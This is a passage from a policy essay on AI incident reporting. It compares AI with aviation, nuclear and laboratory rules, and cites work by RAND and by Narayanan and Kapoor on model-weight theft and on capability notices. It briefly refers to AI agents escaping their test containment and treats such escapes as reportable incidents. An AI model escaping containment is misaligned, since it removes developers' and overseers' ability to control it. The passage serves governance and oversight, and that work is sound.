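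**Published lessons.** Officials could publish lessons without new powers, provided they left out details useful to attackers. TWA's pilots needed to know about United's near miss. A short public notice describing how an AI agent escaped, without naming the company, could similarly prompt other developers to check their records, as OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to do.

### Where the comparison misleads

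Michael Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (RAND, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and stresses the difference between governing physical and non-physical assets. Inspectors can find missing fuel rods or vials by counting them, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft. A rule that requires notice "upon discovery" of a theft therefore gives less protection for weights than for anthrax, and AI companies would need good network monitoring for such a deadline to be useful.

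In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an AI system is safe depends largely on who uses it and in what setting, so it can't be determined by examining the model alone. A cracked reactor lid is dangerous whoever owns it, but a model that explains laboratory procedures may help a student or a terrorist, and the developer often can't tell which. If they are right, a notice about a capability should include who will have access to the model and what protections surround it, and officials should not read the notice like a report of a broken part.

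The objection is weaker for agents that escape from tests, because the fault then lies in the company's own containment. These escapes resemble laboratory releases quite closely, and rules requiring immediate notice and a fuller form a week later would suit them well. A dangerous capability is different because the model may be working exactly as its designers intended. Reactor and aircraft rules mostly cover departures from an approved design, but there is no approved design that sets a frontier model's level of knowledge about viruses.

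The rule on restricted experiments avoids that problem because it covers dangerous work that goes to plan. But a biologist knows before starting whether an experiment is on the list, while a developer training a general-purpose model can only forecast what the model will be able to do. Prior approval would therefore suit a narrower group of projects, such as training a model mainly on biological sequence data, for which the 2023 executive order set a much lower reporting threshold. For general-purpose models, officials would still need a notice based on test results.
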